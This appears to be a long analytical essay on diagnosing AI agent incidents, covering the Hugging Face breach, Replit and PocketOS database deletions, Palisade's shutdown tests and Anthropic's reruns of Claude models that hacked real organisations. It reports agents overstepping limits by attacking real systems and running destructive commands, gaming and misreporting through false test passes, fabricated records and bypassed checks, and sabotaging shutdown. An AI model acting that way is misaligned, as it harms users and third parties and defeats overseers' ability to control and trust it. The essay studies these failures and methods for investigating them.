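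One could separate the two influences by changing one at a time. If several models with the same file argued in the comments and only this one published an attack, the difference would be due to the model. If most of them published attacks, and stopped when given a neutral file, the operator's words would be the more important cause. The essay reports no such comparison. Both probably mattered, with the model likely contributing a readiness to turn a combative persona into a harmful act. Some models might adopt the tone of such a file without its grudges.

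The judgment also depends on whose objections count. The agent had strong reason to expect that Shambaugh would object to false claims about himself. It had less reason to expect an objection from its operator, because the file suggested that he liked confrontation. The case against the model is fairly weak if a disposition failure means ignoring the user, but stronger if the model should also respect people who never agreed to deal with it. Most developers would want that, whatever a customer had written in a file. The essay recommends that operators write specific prohibitions, such as a rule against publishing anything about identifiable people without approval. That would help, but operators are unlikely to forbid an attack they have not foreseen.

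### Ambiguous instructions

Critics of findings like these often reply that the model was confused. A dispute in 2025 showed how much can depend on the wording of the instructions. Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, gave models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that their computer was about to shut down. OpenAI's o3 sometimes sabotaged the shutdown and kept working. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind argued that the models had received two conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, and that it was unclear which took priority. When they stated explicitly that allowing the shutdown took priority, the resistance disappeared. Palisade later tested more models with clearer instructions and reported that some still interfered.

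Both sides may be right about the models they tested. Misunderstanding is a good explanation when resistance ends as soon as somebody states the priority, but a poor one when a model keeps interfering after an explicit prohibition. The dispute is also a reason not to infer a desire for self-preservation from behaviour that could be explained by the model trying to finish its list of problems.

The instructions in the Hugging Face case were clearer. They named the permitted flaw and ruled out other methods. The best answer to the claim that the agents misunderstood is that agents themselves wrote that they had no permission to break into another company. The ban could still be read as a scoring rule, like a rule in a puzzle, and many agents treated it as an obstacle to get around, but a scoring rule would not have given them that permission.

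The hundredfold drop under OpenAI's commercial instructions resembles the DeepMind result, but it does not by itself show that the original prompt was to blame, because an instruction can either give a model new information or add weight to information it already has. An agent that has written that an attack is unauthorised learns little from being told to stay within bounds. If the instruction still stops it, the agent probably understood the limit before and gave it too little weight. This is an inference, because OpenAI did not run the comparison on those particular agents, but it fits the transcripts better than the explanation that the agents were confused.

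### Rewards for passing tests

Another reply is that the agents understood what they were doing, but the fault lies with the people who trained them, because OpenAI had rewarded the models for this behavior. That is probably how the disposition arose. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, written before OpenAI published its full account, had already described the attack as a model pursuing success on its task in ways its makers did not intend. But the models can still have the disposition even if their trainers are to blame for it.

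The reply would be stronger if the behaviour disappeared without the reward, and *AI Village reacts to HuggingFace incident* offers some evidence that it does. AI Village, a project that gives agents open-ended goals, has asked its agents to reduce global poverty and suffering, and none of them exceeded their limits to do it. The post suggests that this is because nobody rewards or selects those agents for success. However, the two cases differ in more than the reward, because an agent can always do a little more about poverty, whereas an ExploitGym agent without a flag has plainly failed.

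The same post reports that o3 cheated on a personality test and that GPT-5.5 cheated at Wordle, a word-guessing game. If nobody was rewarding them for winning, the cheating was a habit carried over from training. Reward hacking also seems to occur outside tests and games. The forum post *Your AIs don't do what you want* says its authors have collected more than 3,000 examples from real use, some of which cost people thousands of dollars. The collection doesn't show how often this happens, and some of the examples may be ordinary mistakes, but it makes it harder to dismiss the behaviour as something that only artificial tests produce.

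### Anthropomorphic readings

Much of the writing about the Hugging Face attack describes the agents as a civilisation with heroes and martyrs. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, Haldar agrees with the neuroscientist Anil Seth that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel took this too far, for example by writing that agents "sacrificed themselves". Haldar would prefer accounts closer to an engineering postmortem or an air-crash report, and considers the attack more a systems problem than an alignment problem.

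The criticism of the language is fair. In *Ajeya Cotra*, a Dwarkesh Podcast interview with one of the investigators, Patel and Cotra discuss agents that risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. Many of these agents had little budget left, or believed that the scorer would reject them whatever they did. One that agreed to end its run early wrote that its own utility was "maybe already near zero". Another cancelled an experiment after estimating that the risk to its task outweighed the benefit. Cotra says that it "chickened out", but a comparison of costs and benefits describes the decision just as well, and neither case requires supposing that the agent was brave or cowardly.

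The case for a disposition failure does not depend on any of that language, because the agents' actions differed as well as their words. They dropped the vetoed email when an agent objected to it on ethical grounds, but continued with another plan that they had also described as out of bounds. One can describe that difference without saying what, if anything, it was like to be one of the agents.

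Haldar is also right that systems failed. OpenAI says the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But a dry style does not settle which causes belong in the report. Air-crash investigators study the cockpit voice recorder as well as the engines, and if a pilot had read a warning aloud and flown on, they would include that in their report.

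## Whether an agent's own account is evidence

The agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote down their reasons before they acted. Almost everything public from the Replit and PocketOS agents was written after the damage, when their users were demanding explanations. A model asked to explain an earlier decision works mainly from the text of the conversation, or whatever part of it the harness has kept, and writes a plausible continuation. That text may include the commands the agent ran and their output, but it includes the agent's reasons only if the agent wrote them out at the time.

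### Lies, confabulations and ignorance

An agent's false statement is a lie if the agent had access to the truth and could use it, but wrote something else. It is a confabulation if the agent had no access to the facts and made up something plausible. An agent may also say something false because it does not know its platform and repeats a general belief that is wrong for the product it is running on. Better documentation would correct this ignorance but would not prevent lying.

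Logs can show that the agent had seen the truth, for example when a test fails and the agent reports a pass one step later. Repeated sampling means restarting the model from the same point many times and asking the same question. It helps to identify confabulation because an invented detail tends to change between answers, whereas a mistaken belief about the platform should come back nearly every time. Small differences are weak evidence of confabulation, since a model may describe its own capabilities slightly differently each time it gets the same prompt, as Creative Collaboration's *Why it's a mistake to ask chatbots about their mistakes* (2025) points out.

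Asking the same question repeatedly can't distinguish an agent that is lying from one that has its facts wrong, because both can answer consistently. It sometimes helps to change the question so that nothing depends on the answer. A lie usually serves some purpose, such as making the work look finished, so lying should then become rarer. An agent that has its facts wrong will still give the same wrong answer.

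### The claim that rollback was impossible

PC Gamer's *'I destroyed months of your work in seconds' says AI coding tool* reports that Lemkin asked the Replit agent whether a rollback was possible. The agent replied that its command had dropped the existing tables and replaced them with empty ones, and that nobody could undo this. In most programming tools, restoring an earlier version of the code doesn't change the database, so the answer was reasonable for a model with general programming knowledge but no knowledge of Replit.

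Replit was an exception, according to its quick-start guide at the time. Neon, the database company behind the feature, describes how Replit swaps the current database for the older copy. According to Replit's current instructions, *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*, a rollback now leaves the database alone unless the user selects an extra option, and customers restore a production database by a separate procedure. The agent's claim would be nearly right under those instructions, but it was about the older system.

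Replit seems to have offered two explanations for what the agent said about rollback. TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* reports Masad's statement that the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs", while SFist says that Replit blamed "hallucination". The first explanation is ignorance and the second is confabulation, and both may apply. The agent's general claim that rollback would not work looks like ignorance. But it also told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database, a specific claim about what Replit had in storage, and without access to the backups it could only have made that up.

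A lie is the least likely explanation for the agent's false answer that recovery was impossible. Calling it a lie would require evidence that the agent had seen the correct instructions, and the answer only made its mistake look worse. According to Fortune (2025), Lemkin thought that the agent had either fabricated the answer or been unaware of the recovery options. If twenty reruns all produced "impossible", that would suggest the agent was unaware of them.

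Two news articles repeated the agent's mistaken claim that the deletion was irreversible as a fact about Replit, even after the claim had been corrected. Hackaday's *Vibe Coding Goes Wrong As AI Wipes Entire Database* reported that Replit had no rollback features that would help and that everything was lost, and Analytics India Magazine's *Replit AI Deletes the Company's Entire Database and Lies About it* also reported that there was no way to reverse the operation.

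### The fabricated records and the test reports

The fabrications that have been dated came before the deletion, although SFist and the OECD entry both treat the fabrications as a cover-up of it. Gil reports in *Replit's AI Agent Wipes Company's Codebase During Vibecoding Session* that the agent had already produced fake reports and invented people by the fourth day of the project. TechTarget dates Lemkin's complaint about fake data and false test reports to 17 July, a day earlier than The Register does. The database of 4,000 fictional people is the only fabrication without a date.

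Still, Lemkin accused the agent of hiding the deletion itself. On 18 July he wrote that "it hid and lied about it" and that it "lied again in our unit tests, claiming they passed". *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* (Athrappully, 2025) quotes these remarks with gaps between them, so it is unclear whether the false test result came before or after the deletion. Lemkin added that he found out when a batch job failed and he pressed the agent to explain why.

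The better candidate for concealment is the agent's first message about the loss, in which it attributed the loss to an unknown event since Lemkin's last login. If the agent's own destructive command was still in its context, the message omitted what the agent had done, and "lie" is a fair word for it. But the message also refers to a break between sessions. If the harness had discarded the earlier session, the agent could see an empty database but no record of having emptied it, and its message was a reasonable inference. A copy of the text the model received would show whether the command was still there.

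Invented records aren't always deceptive. Programmers often fill an unfinished app with made-up customers to see whether its pages work, and an agent that does the same has done nothing wrong if it says the customers are made up. Gil also reports a parallel, fake algorithm that made the system appear functional, which is harder to excuse. If the agent passed off the fake algorithm as the real one, the cause is more likely a habit of producing work that looks finished than ignorance of Replit.

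For the test reports, a log would show whether the agent ran the test and what the result was. If the test ran and failed, reporting a pass was a lie, unless the agent misread the output. If the agent never ran the test, its claim may have been a confabulation, though it could also see from its context that no test had run. In that case, asking "Which command did you use to run the test?" would be more useful than asking whether it had lied. The test may also have run and passed, but only against invented data, which would make the test worthless even though the report was accurate.

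### "I panicked instead of thinking"

Under the heading "how this happened", the agent gave Lemkin a list of five items: it had seen empty queries, panicked, ignored his directive, run a destructive command without asking, and destroyed months of his work. A log could confirm or refute most of these, but it wouldn't record panic, which is the only item that explains anything.

The claim is testable if it is taken to mean that no reasoning came between the empty query and the command, which may well be true. But Analytics India Magazine reports that the agent also said it had assumed the command would be safe, which is a different explanation. Wrongly judging the command safe would be at least partly a competence failure, whereas running it without any assessment would be reckless. The missing transcript would show which explanation is closer to what happened.

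A reader comment under Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* suggests that a model asked for its reasons picks an excuse from its training text that is common enough to be plausible. This confabulation reading fits "I panicked" well, because people often write that after accidents. Rerunning the model many times from the same point would test it. If "I was rushing" and "I misread the status" came up about as often as "I panicked", we could learn nothing about the deletion from the word "panicked".

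### A question that contains the answer

Lemkin asked the agent, "So you deleted our entire database without permission during a code and action freeze?" It answered yes and continued, "I deleted the entire database without permission during an active code and action freeze." Everything in that sentence except the word "active" came from the question.

Lemkin's accusation was true on the main point, since Replit accepts that its agent deleted the data. But a confession is evidence only to the extent that a guilty agent is more likely to give it than an innocent one, and models are prone to sycophancy. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model says yes to an accusation like Lemkin's 95% of the time when it is guilty and 60% of the time when it is innocent. If guilt and innocence were equally likely beforehand, a yes raises the probability of guilt only to 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.60), or about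 61%. Now suppose that a neutral question, such as "What happened to the database?", leads a guilty model to name its own command 70% of the time and an innocent one to blame itself 5% of the time. A confession then raises the probability of guilt to about 93%, even though guilty models confess less often when asked neutrally.

Nobody has published such rates for Replit's agent. One could estimate them by accusing it of things it had not done.

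The errors in the rest of the confession all made the agent look worse, which suggests that its tendency to agree shaped the details too. The agent wrote that it had destroyed "months" of work, but SaaStr says the deletion came after nine days. It falsely described the personal data as permanently lost. It also wrote that business operations were "completely down" and that users could not reach the platform, although SaaStr was still building the app. When Lemkin asked it to rate the severity of its actions, it gave itself 95 out of 100.

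That doesn't make the confession as credible as Railway's admissions about its API. Railway had something to lose by admitting a fault, but the agent didn't, and its training may have rewarded contrition.

The agent apparently played down its faults in one apology and overstated the damage in the next. Tom's Hardware describes the first, an email that the agent wrote at Lemkin's request the day before he discovered the deletion. Lemkin complained that the email was full of half-truths and, in a post that Athrappully quotes, that it "hid the worst facts". Goedecke, in *Do not yell at the language model*, uses the episode to argue that forcing a model to admit a mistake is a bad idea in any case.

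Lemkin drew a similar lesson, telling Fortune that if he had known more, he would not have relied on the agent "when it told me it deleted the database" and would have found that it was wrong. He probably meant that he would have questioned whether the data was gone for good, not whether the agent had deleted it.

### The PocketOS agent's account

The PocketOS agent wrote its account "when asked to explain itself", according to Crane. The exact question isn't public, so outsiders can't judge how leading it was. The account mixes claims of very different kinds. Gizmodo's *Claude-Powered Agent Apparently Deletes Company Database, Debases Itself Further in Confession* prints it at length.

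| What the agent wrote | What could check it |
|---|---|
| Nobody had asked it to delete anything. | The user's messages in the session. Railway accepts the claim. |
| It had not read Railway's documentation or checked whether environments shared the volume. | The log of the agent's tool calls. |
| It had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. | Reasoning written before the deletion, if there was any. |
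| It had meant to fix the credential mismatch. | The same reasoning. The order of events fits. |
| It had violated "every principle" it was given. | The full list of its instructions. The claim is almost certainly too broad. |

The agent's claim that it guessed would matter most for a diagnosis, because an agent that believed it was deleting test storage had at least misunderstood the danger. This claim also has the least support. The account opens by quoting a rule against guessing and then describes what the agent did as a guess, so the agent may have taken the word from the rule. If the project's rules had said "never rush", the agent might have confessed to rushing. One could test this by giving the same model the same session without that rule and asking it for an explanation.

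Gizmodo's reporter doubts that any chatbot can divide blame accurately, and writes that a confession this forceful would make him worry that the mistake was his own. One user commenting on a repost of Crane's article on a FreeBSD forum compared the confession to one from a tarot deck. Another replied that "confess" is acceptable if it means only that the program listed the rules it had broken. The second user is right, but most readers assume a confession includes a reason.

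### Experiments on self-explanation

A model can explain itself wrongly even when it has nothing to hide. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) traced the computations inside Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done this, it described the method taught in school, adding the 6 and the 9 and carrying the 1. Its answer reproduced how people explain addition, and an agent that says "I panicked" may likewise be reproducing how people explain their mistakes.

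Models may have some access to their own processing, though. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic recorded the internal pattern a model forms for a concept, added it to the model's processing during an unrelated conversation, and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the best performers, noticed and named the concept in about 20% of trials under the best settings. In 100 trials with nothing injected, it never reported an injected thought.

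Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to an incident inquiry. He put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and then asked whether it had meant to write it. The model usually called the word an accident. When he also added the pattern for "bread" to the model's processing of the earlier text, it accepted the word as intended more often and sometimes invented a reason for choosing it. The model's answer therefore depended on its internal state as well as the visible conversation, but Lindsey could change that state to make the model claim an intention it had never had.

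Training can make admissions more reliable. *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (Joglekar and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI researchers trained a version of GPT-5 to follow each answer with a statement of whether it had obeyed its instructions. They rewarded that statement only for honesty, and it did not affect the reward for the answer. On tests meant to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and then failed to admit it in an average of 4.4% of cases. Unlike Lemkin's question, the request for a confession came after good answers as well as bad ones. The confessions identify which instruction the model broke but, as the arithmetic example suggests, they may not identify the cause.

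### Experiments on chains of thought

A chain of thought is better evidence than a confession in one respect, because the model writes it before acting and before anyone has accused it of anything. But it can still omit something that influenced the model's decision. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favoured one of the options. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the chain of thought mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. When the hint was a statement that the model had obtained the answer through unauthorised access, Claude acknowledged using it 41% of the time and R1 19%.

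The researchers also trained a model on questions where a hint pointed to a wrong answer and the wrong answer earned the reward. The model learned to give the rewarded answer in more than 99% of cases, but in most versions of the experiment it mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time.

These hints were easy to use, so the model didn't need to write about them. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025) that the result changes when a task is too hard to do without written working. When METR repeated the hint experiment in 2025 with hints that took real calculation to use, the models almost always revealed in their reasoning that they were using them.

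Models also seem to have little control over the wording of their reasoning. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought* (2026) asked them to solve problems while following a rule about wording, such as answering a genetics question without using the word "chromosome". Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed such rules 61.9% of the time in its final answer, but only 2.7% of the time in its chain of thought. A model that can't keep one word out of its reasoning is unlikely to be writing that reasoning to suit an investigator. Most of these experiments used models older than the ones in the 2026 incidents, though, and later models may have more control.

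If a chain of thought never mentions a rule, that is only weak evidence that the model broke it unknowingly, because the rule may still have been in the model's context and the model may even have used it. An explicit remark that an action is unauthorised, like the one from the Hugging Face agent, is much stronger evidence of a knowing violation, because the model had plainly connected the limit with what it was about to do. Chains of thought also reveal most when a task requires written planning, as a long attack does.

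An agent's reasons are harder to interpret when they favour going ahead. In the study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a user asked the model for a cosine calculation it couldn't do and suggested an answer. The model worked backwards, choosing an intermediate value that would lead to the user's number, then wrote out the steps as if it had calculated them in order. An agent that writes that some live-looking records are probably a copy may likewise be working backwards from a decision to go ahead.

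### Stating a rule and weighing it

SecureWorld writes that the agent in the PocketOS deletion "had the rule" and broke it anyway. A harness usually sends its standing instructions to the model with every request, so the rules the agent quoted afterwards were probably already in its context when it deleted the volume. In Lemkin's case, Hackaday reports that the agent quoted a directive against changes from a project file called replit.md. If the harness loaded that file in every session, that agent had the directive too.

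But a model can have a rule in its context without weighing it. When the user asks about a deletion, the question directs the model's attention to the rules on deletion. A model that applies them correctly at that point may not have connected them with its task an hour earlier. The PocketOS agent might have considered the rule and overridden it, or it might never have recognised that a rule about git commands applied to a storage volume. It could have written the same confession in either case. An agent that had lost the rule altogether could also have written it, if the user's complaint restated the rule, as Yue's question did in the OpenClaw case.

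A confession is therefore evidence that the model can now state the rule and recognise that the action broke it. This makes one competence failure, an inability to understand the rule, unlikely. It does not show that the model weighed the rule when it acted, and a disposition failure requires at least that the model could have noticed the rule then. The specific claims in a confession are still useful leads because they name files, commands and checks that an investigator can look for in the logs. Written reasoning from before the action is better evidence, but people can misread that too. Anthropic had full transcripts of its own incidents and still had to withdraw a claim about what its models had believed.

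## Rerunning incidents to test their causes

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic reported that three Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests of their hacking skills. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the events as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". This first explanation relied heavily on what the models had written during the attacks. Anthropic withdrew the judgment in September, after rerunning the models from points partway through the recorded incidents.

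### Two diagnoses of the same intrusions

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises in which models had to retrieve a hidden flag, as in ExploitGym. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. But the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the contractor that built the environments. The instructions did not limit where a model could look for the flag.

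Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name was almost the same as its fictional target's. An internal research model, about as capable as Mythos 5, broke into an unrelated organisation's system after its own target shut down.

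In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task, but the command to do so failed, and it then entered another organisation's machine. It tried to give up seven more times during the run. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further case as serious as these four.

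The July diagnosis depended on what the models believed. A model that has been told it has no internet access may reasonably assume that whatever it reaches is part of the exercise. Hacking exercises often include realistic details, so a convincing target isn't clear proof that the target is real. Anthropic was also somewhat encouraged that the internal research model, the newest of the three, had stopped once it recognised a real company.

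Some facts in the July report already fitted this diagnosis badly. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and carried on. Mythos 5 wrote early in its run that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then concluded that the internet was simulated. It went to great lengths to publish the package, and Anthropic thought a human participant doing the same would probably have realised that this was no longer just a test.

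In September Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed", and said it had made this mistake because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. It still regarded the configuration error as the immediate cause, but now also blamed biased reasoning and recklessness in the models.

### Four methods and their weaknesses

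Anthropic's researchers began by reading each model's chain of thought alongside its actions. A chain of thought can omit things, as in the experiments with hints, and it can also mislead the reader. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems flagged only about 1% of the actions in the Mythos 5 transcript, because the model's reasoning led the system to treat everything as simulated. It flagged about 50% when the reasoning was removed.

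The researchers also asked follow-up questions by cutting a transcript off at a chosen point, inserting a question as if a person had interrupted, and collecting the model's answers. The wording affected the answers. "What's going on?" often produced a different answer from "Are you connected to the real internet?"

Resampling tests what a model does rather than how it explains itself. The researchers restart the model from a point in the transcript, change one piece of evidence, and count how often it still takes the harmful action. If a false belief caused the action, correcting the belief should prevent it. But an edited transcript may not look quite like the original environment, and in the longer reruns another Claude model invented the outside systems' responses. The restarted model also inherits hours of its own earlier activity, so it may partly be continuing a pattern.

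*If we had a misalignment warning shot* gives a simpler example of this approach, which it calls "model forensics". Researchers asked Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking to add an automatic check to a software library and save its work. The library already contained many errors, so the check blocked the save. In 13% of runs, the model bypassed the check, against its instructions, and its chain of thought mentioned how much work fixing the errors would take.

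Fewer errors led to fewer workarounds, as expected if laziness was the cause. The model never gave the wrong answer when the researchers described the situation in the third person, which is evidence that it had not misunderstood what it should do. The researchers concluded that the laziness was real. They found no substantial evidence of misalignment, partly because the model did not try to hide its shortcut, though they warn that their test could have missed concealment.

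Anthropic's fourth method was interpretability, the study of a model's internal activity. One tool describes that activity in a paragraph of ordinary language, and another measures how closely the activity resembles what usually precedes a particular word. The paragraphs can be made up, and single words are hard to interpret, so Anthropic gave more weight to results that both tools supported.

No method reveals the true cause directly, so *Model Incrimination*, a paper on the same problem, looks for agreement between independent experiments. Anthropic says it trusts chains of thought and follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience with them. That preference is surprising after the July mistake. Resampling seems better for testing whether a false belief caused the harm, since it can show whether changing the belief changes the action.

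Language models graded most of the results, and people could not check every grade. A grader's bias should affect the grades of edited and unedited transcripts in roughly the same way, so comparisons between them are more reliable than the individual percentages.

### How Mythos 5 read the evidence

Anthropic first checked whether Mythos 5 could recognise the real internet. Researchers showed the output of each action in the incident, on its own, to a fresh copy of the model and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged that 79% of the outputs came from a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly described the evidence as real after only three actions, or about 1%. It described the evidence as part of the simulation after 72% of actions and did not address the question after the other 27%.

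This is better evidence of biased reasoning than of a simple lack of ability, but the gap overstates the bias. The copies answered a direct question, while the incident figure includes only what the model volunteered. The copies also lacked the context of the exercise, including Anthropic's false statement that there was no internet access. Even an unbiased reader who had been told that would give some realistic details less weight.

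Suppose such a reader starts with a 1% chance that the internet is real, and each realistic output is three times as likely to come from a real system as from a simulated one. After one output the chance is still only about 3%, so it is reasonable to treat that output as simulated. After five independent outputs the chance is about 71%. The reader could still think the internet was simulated by supposing that a very thorough simulation would produce all five, but Mythos 5 had far more than five. Mythos 5 also never systematically tested whether the internet was real.

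The follow-up questions suggest that the model's stated view depended on how far into the run it was. Shortly after it committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged in up to 88% of answers that its actions might affect real systems. Within about 200 actions, that rate fell to around 15%, and it was near zero by the time the model published the package. After the harness compacted the model's context for a second time, the rate jumped to about 40%. If the model's view had been based on the evidence, it probably would not have changed so much when the harness only shortened the conversation.

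Mythos 5 also acknowledged possible harm more often, in 27% of answers rather than 13%, when the researchers described the question as a private note that no operator would read. When it admitted some chance of harm and they asked why it was continuing, in 56% of cases it switched to claiming certainty that everything was simulated. It stopped or limited its actions in 7%. In one exchange it put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then called that figure a "lazy hedge" and lowered it to between 1 and 2%.

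These answers are an inconsistent measure of the model's belief. In a separate experiment that started from points just before the model committed to its plan, it acknowledged possible real-world impact in only 10% of answers when the evidence was unedited. Anthropic does not explain why this is so far below the 88% peak. The contradictions make it hard to accept all the answers as honest, but they don't show which ones were.

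Interpretability added little evidence. In 44 of the 234 actions where the model's text referred to a simulation, the paragraph tool detected a signal that the environment was real. The tool also produced descriptions such as "building a justification for continuing" in 4% of the follow-up answers in which the model called its actions harmless and its environment simulated. But the model was writing an argument for continuing, so the tool may have been describing the text. Anthropic calls these results inconclusive on their own and found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being dishonest.

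### Stronger evidence and one unambiguous line

The resampling experiments provide better evidence about the cause. Researchers edited the output that came just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, making the internet look more real, for instance by adding genuine certificate details. In about 88% of runs, up from 11%, the model then wrote that its target might be real. But it still acted outside the test environment in about 45% of runs, about as often as without the edit. Evidence that the internet was fake did not clearly change its actions either.

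This is the strongest result in favour of a disposition failure, because weakening a mistaken belief should have made the model's actions less common if that belief had been driving them. In one run, the model wrote in its reasoning that the repository was real "or a very complete simulation" and then added "proceeding regardless".

The model's uncertainty about whether the situation was real was a reason to stop, though a defender could cite it in the model's defense. If there was even a 5% chance that the package would reach strangers' computers, the model was taking a serious risk with other people's systems to pass a test.

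The next experiment supports the opposing view. Researchers added a line stating that the host was live on the public internet and was not a replica. Mythos 5 then never continued with its original plan, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated place to publish the package. Its willingness to attack therefore depended on what it knew. By the test of the more knowledgeable model, certainty that the host was on the real internet would have prevented this attack, so in that sense a false belief was one of its causes.

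These results are compatible. The model would hold back when it was certain that the target was real, but not when it was uncertain. That fits the definition of recklessness better than it fits innocent error or a wish to cause harm. Most systems an agent encounters aren't labeled as real, so holding back only when certain offers little protection.

Anthropic does not report a rerun with its false statement about internet access removed from the opening instructions. That would be one of the most useful reruns, because it would show how much of the behaviour depended on the testers' mistake.

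### A reminder that wears off

In another experiment, researchers inserted a message saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope and that the model must not interact with any others. Without the message, Mythos 5 never stopped. When the message came immediately before the model's next action, it stopped at once in 90% of reruns. It stopped in 55% with one turn in between and in 40% with three.

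Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect" and suspects that it contributed to the biased reading of evidence. The models showed the same pattern in the other two incidents that Anthropic studied closely.

Mythos 5 still had the text of the rule, which was only three turns old, but gave it less weight as its own activity accumulated. This complicates the competence explanation, which the result appears to support because the model seems to have lost track of the rule. Yue suspected a different kind of loss with OpenClaw, where compaction may have removed her instruction altogether.

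The original model never received this rule, however, so its recorded actions took no account of it. If the researchers left those actions in after the inserted message, as they seem to have done, the edited transcript showed a model receiving a clear prohibition and carrying on for three turns. The restarted model may have followed that example. A cleaner experiment would give the rule at the start and let the model act from there.

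Anthropic calls the message a reminder, but it also gave the model new information, because the original instructions did not state which systems were in scope. The 90% figure therefore suggests that clearer instructions might have helped. The 40% figure suggests that stating a limit once may not be enough for a run of thousands of actions.

### The internal research model and the permitted exit

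The internal research model spent roughly 50,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text) investigating whether it was on the real internet, but wrongly concluded that it was in a replica of the entire internet. Another copy, shown the same observations one at a time, judged 66% of them to be evidence of a real system, compared with 31% in the original reasoning. When researchers reran this period, the model again concluded in 75% of cases that the internet was simulated.

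Some of the evidence did point towards a simulation, such as a few replies that had arrived implausibly fast. The gap between 31% and 66% is also much smaller than the one for Mythos 5, though Anthropic warns that the comparison is uneven because this model was already reasoning about the question. When researchers later asked the model about the bias, it acknowledged at least some in every answer. But their question described the bias in detail and may have led the model to agree, which makes those answers weaker evidence.

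Anthropic had been encouraged in July when this model recognised a real company and stopped, but resampling weakened that evidence. When researchers restarted the model from the same point, it backed away within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs. It never did so when they made the company look fictitious, and always did when they began its reasoning with a statement that the situation was real.

Anthropic points out that a low chance of stopping at any one point does not mean the model would have continued forever. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in each further stretch of ten actions, it would have about a 43% chance (1 − 0.945¹⁰) of stopping within a hundred actions. But its decisions may not be independent, because a model that has explained away one warning may explain away the next, and could then continue indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which possibility is closer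 to the truth.

Researchers saw a much greater effect when they changed the instructions to let the model end the task without penalty if its environment had failed and it gave a valid reason. The model gave up within four turns in every run restarted from the moment it discovered that its target was down, and within ten turns in 40% of runs restarted from its later deliberation about whether the internet was real.

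The model was therefore able to stop, and would do so when the instructions made stopping an acceptable result. Otherwise, it kept looking for something to attack. When researchers showed it only unambiguous evidence that the internet was real, it never attacked the real targets, but it always then looked for simulated ones. That search could lead it to mistake another real system for part of the exercise.

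The fourth incident also suggests that being able to exit matters, because the early version of Opus 4.6 repeatedly tried to do so and the harness failed. These attempts make Anthropic less worried about that model, although the model never questioned in its chain of thought whether it was authorised to attack the other organisation. Anthropic does not report giving Mythos 5 the same exit, so it is unclear whether it would have taken it. The internal model may have been less determined, or its test may have been better.

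### Opus 4.7 and the question of permission

Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It answered yes 89% of the time when researchers asked whether its target was a real company, but it also answered yes 75% of the time when they asked whether it was authorised to access the system. It usually assumed that the company had made an arrangement with the organisers of the exercise, because the site was reachable from the exercise network and had the right name.

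The researchers therefore changed the evidence about ownership and permission separately. In unmodified reruns, the model interacted with the company's system in about 69% of cases. Adding a registration record for a business several years old hardly changed this rate, as one would expect if the model already thought the company was real. Adding a system notice that access was not permitted reduced the rate to about 23%, mostly for actions that only read information. A direct note from the operator prohibiting access reduced it to zero.

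This is good evidence that a false belief about permission helped cause the attack. The model responded to information that corrected the belief, and in most cases a notice on the system itself was enough, without an explicit order from its operator. Mythos 5, by contrast, had barely responded to stronger signs that its target was real.

However, the model could have noticed the problem. In the reruns, it questioned ownership or authorisation in its chain of thought only 1.5% of the time. When researchers asked who had granted permission and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model said every time that it had no permission. The question was pointed, so some of that agreement may have been sycophancy. But the model had found hundreds of real users' records and had no message from anyone authorising it to read them. Attacking without checking was reckless even if it sincerely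 thought it had permission.

### Other models in the same position

Comparing several models on the same transcript also helps separate the effect of the evidence from the model's disposition. In reruns starting where Mythos 5 had committed to its plan, it declined to proceed on the next turn about 23% of the time, compared with about 85% for Mythos 5.1 and 100% for Opus 5. All three received the same text, including the false statement about internet access, so the situation alone can't explain why they acted so differently.

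The comparison is imperfect because Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 were continuing a record of another model's actions, and a model may find it easier to reject a plan it would not have written. No model was better in every situation, either. At a decision point in the internal research model's transcript, Opus 5 almost never held back, while the older Opus 4.6 held back in about 85% of runs. Caution evidently depends on the kind of situation as well as on the model.

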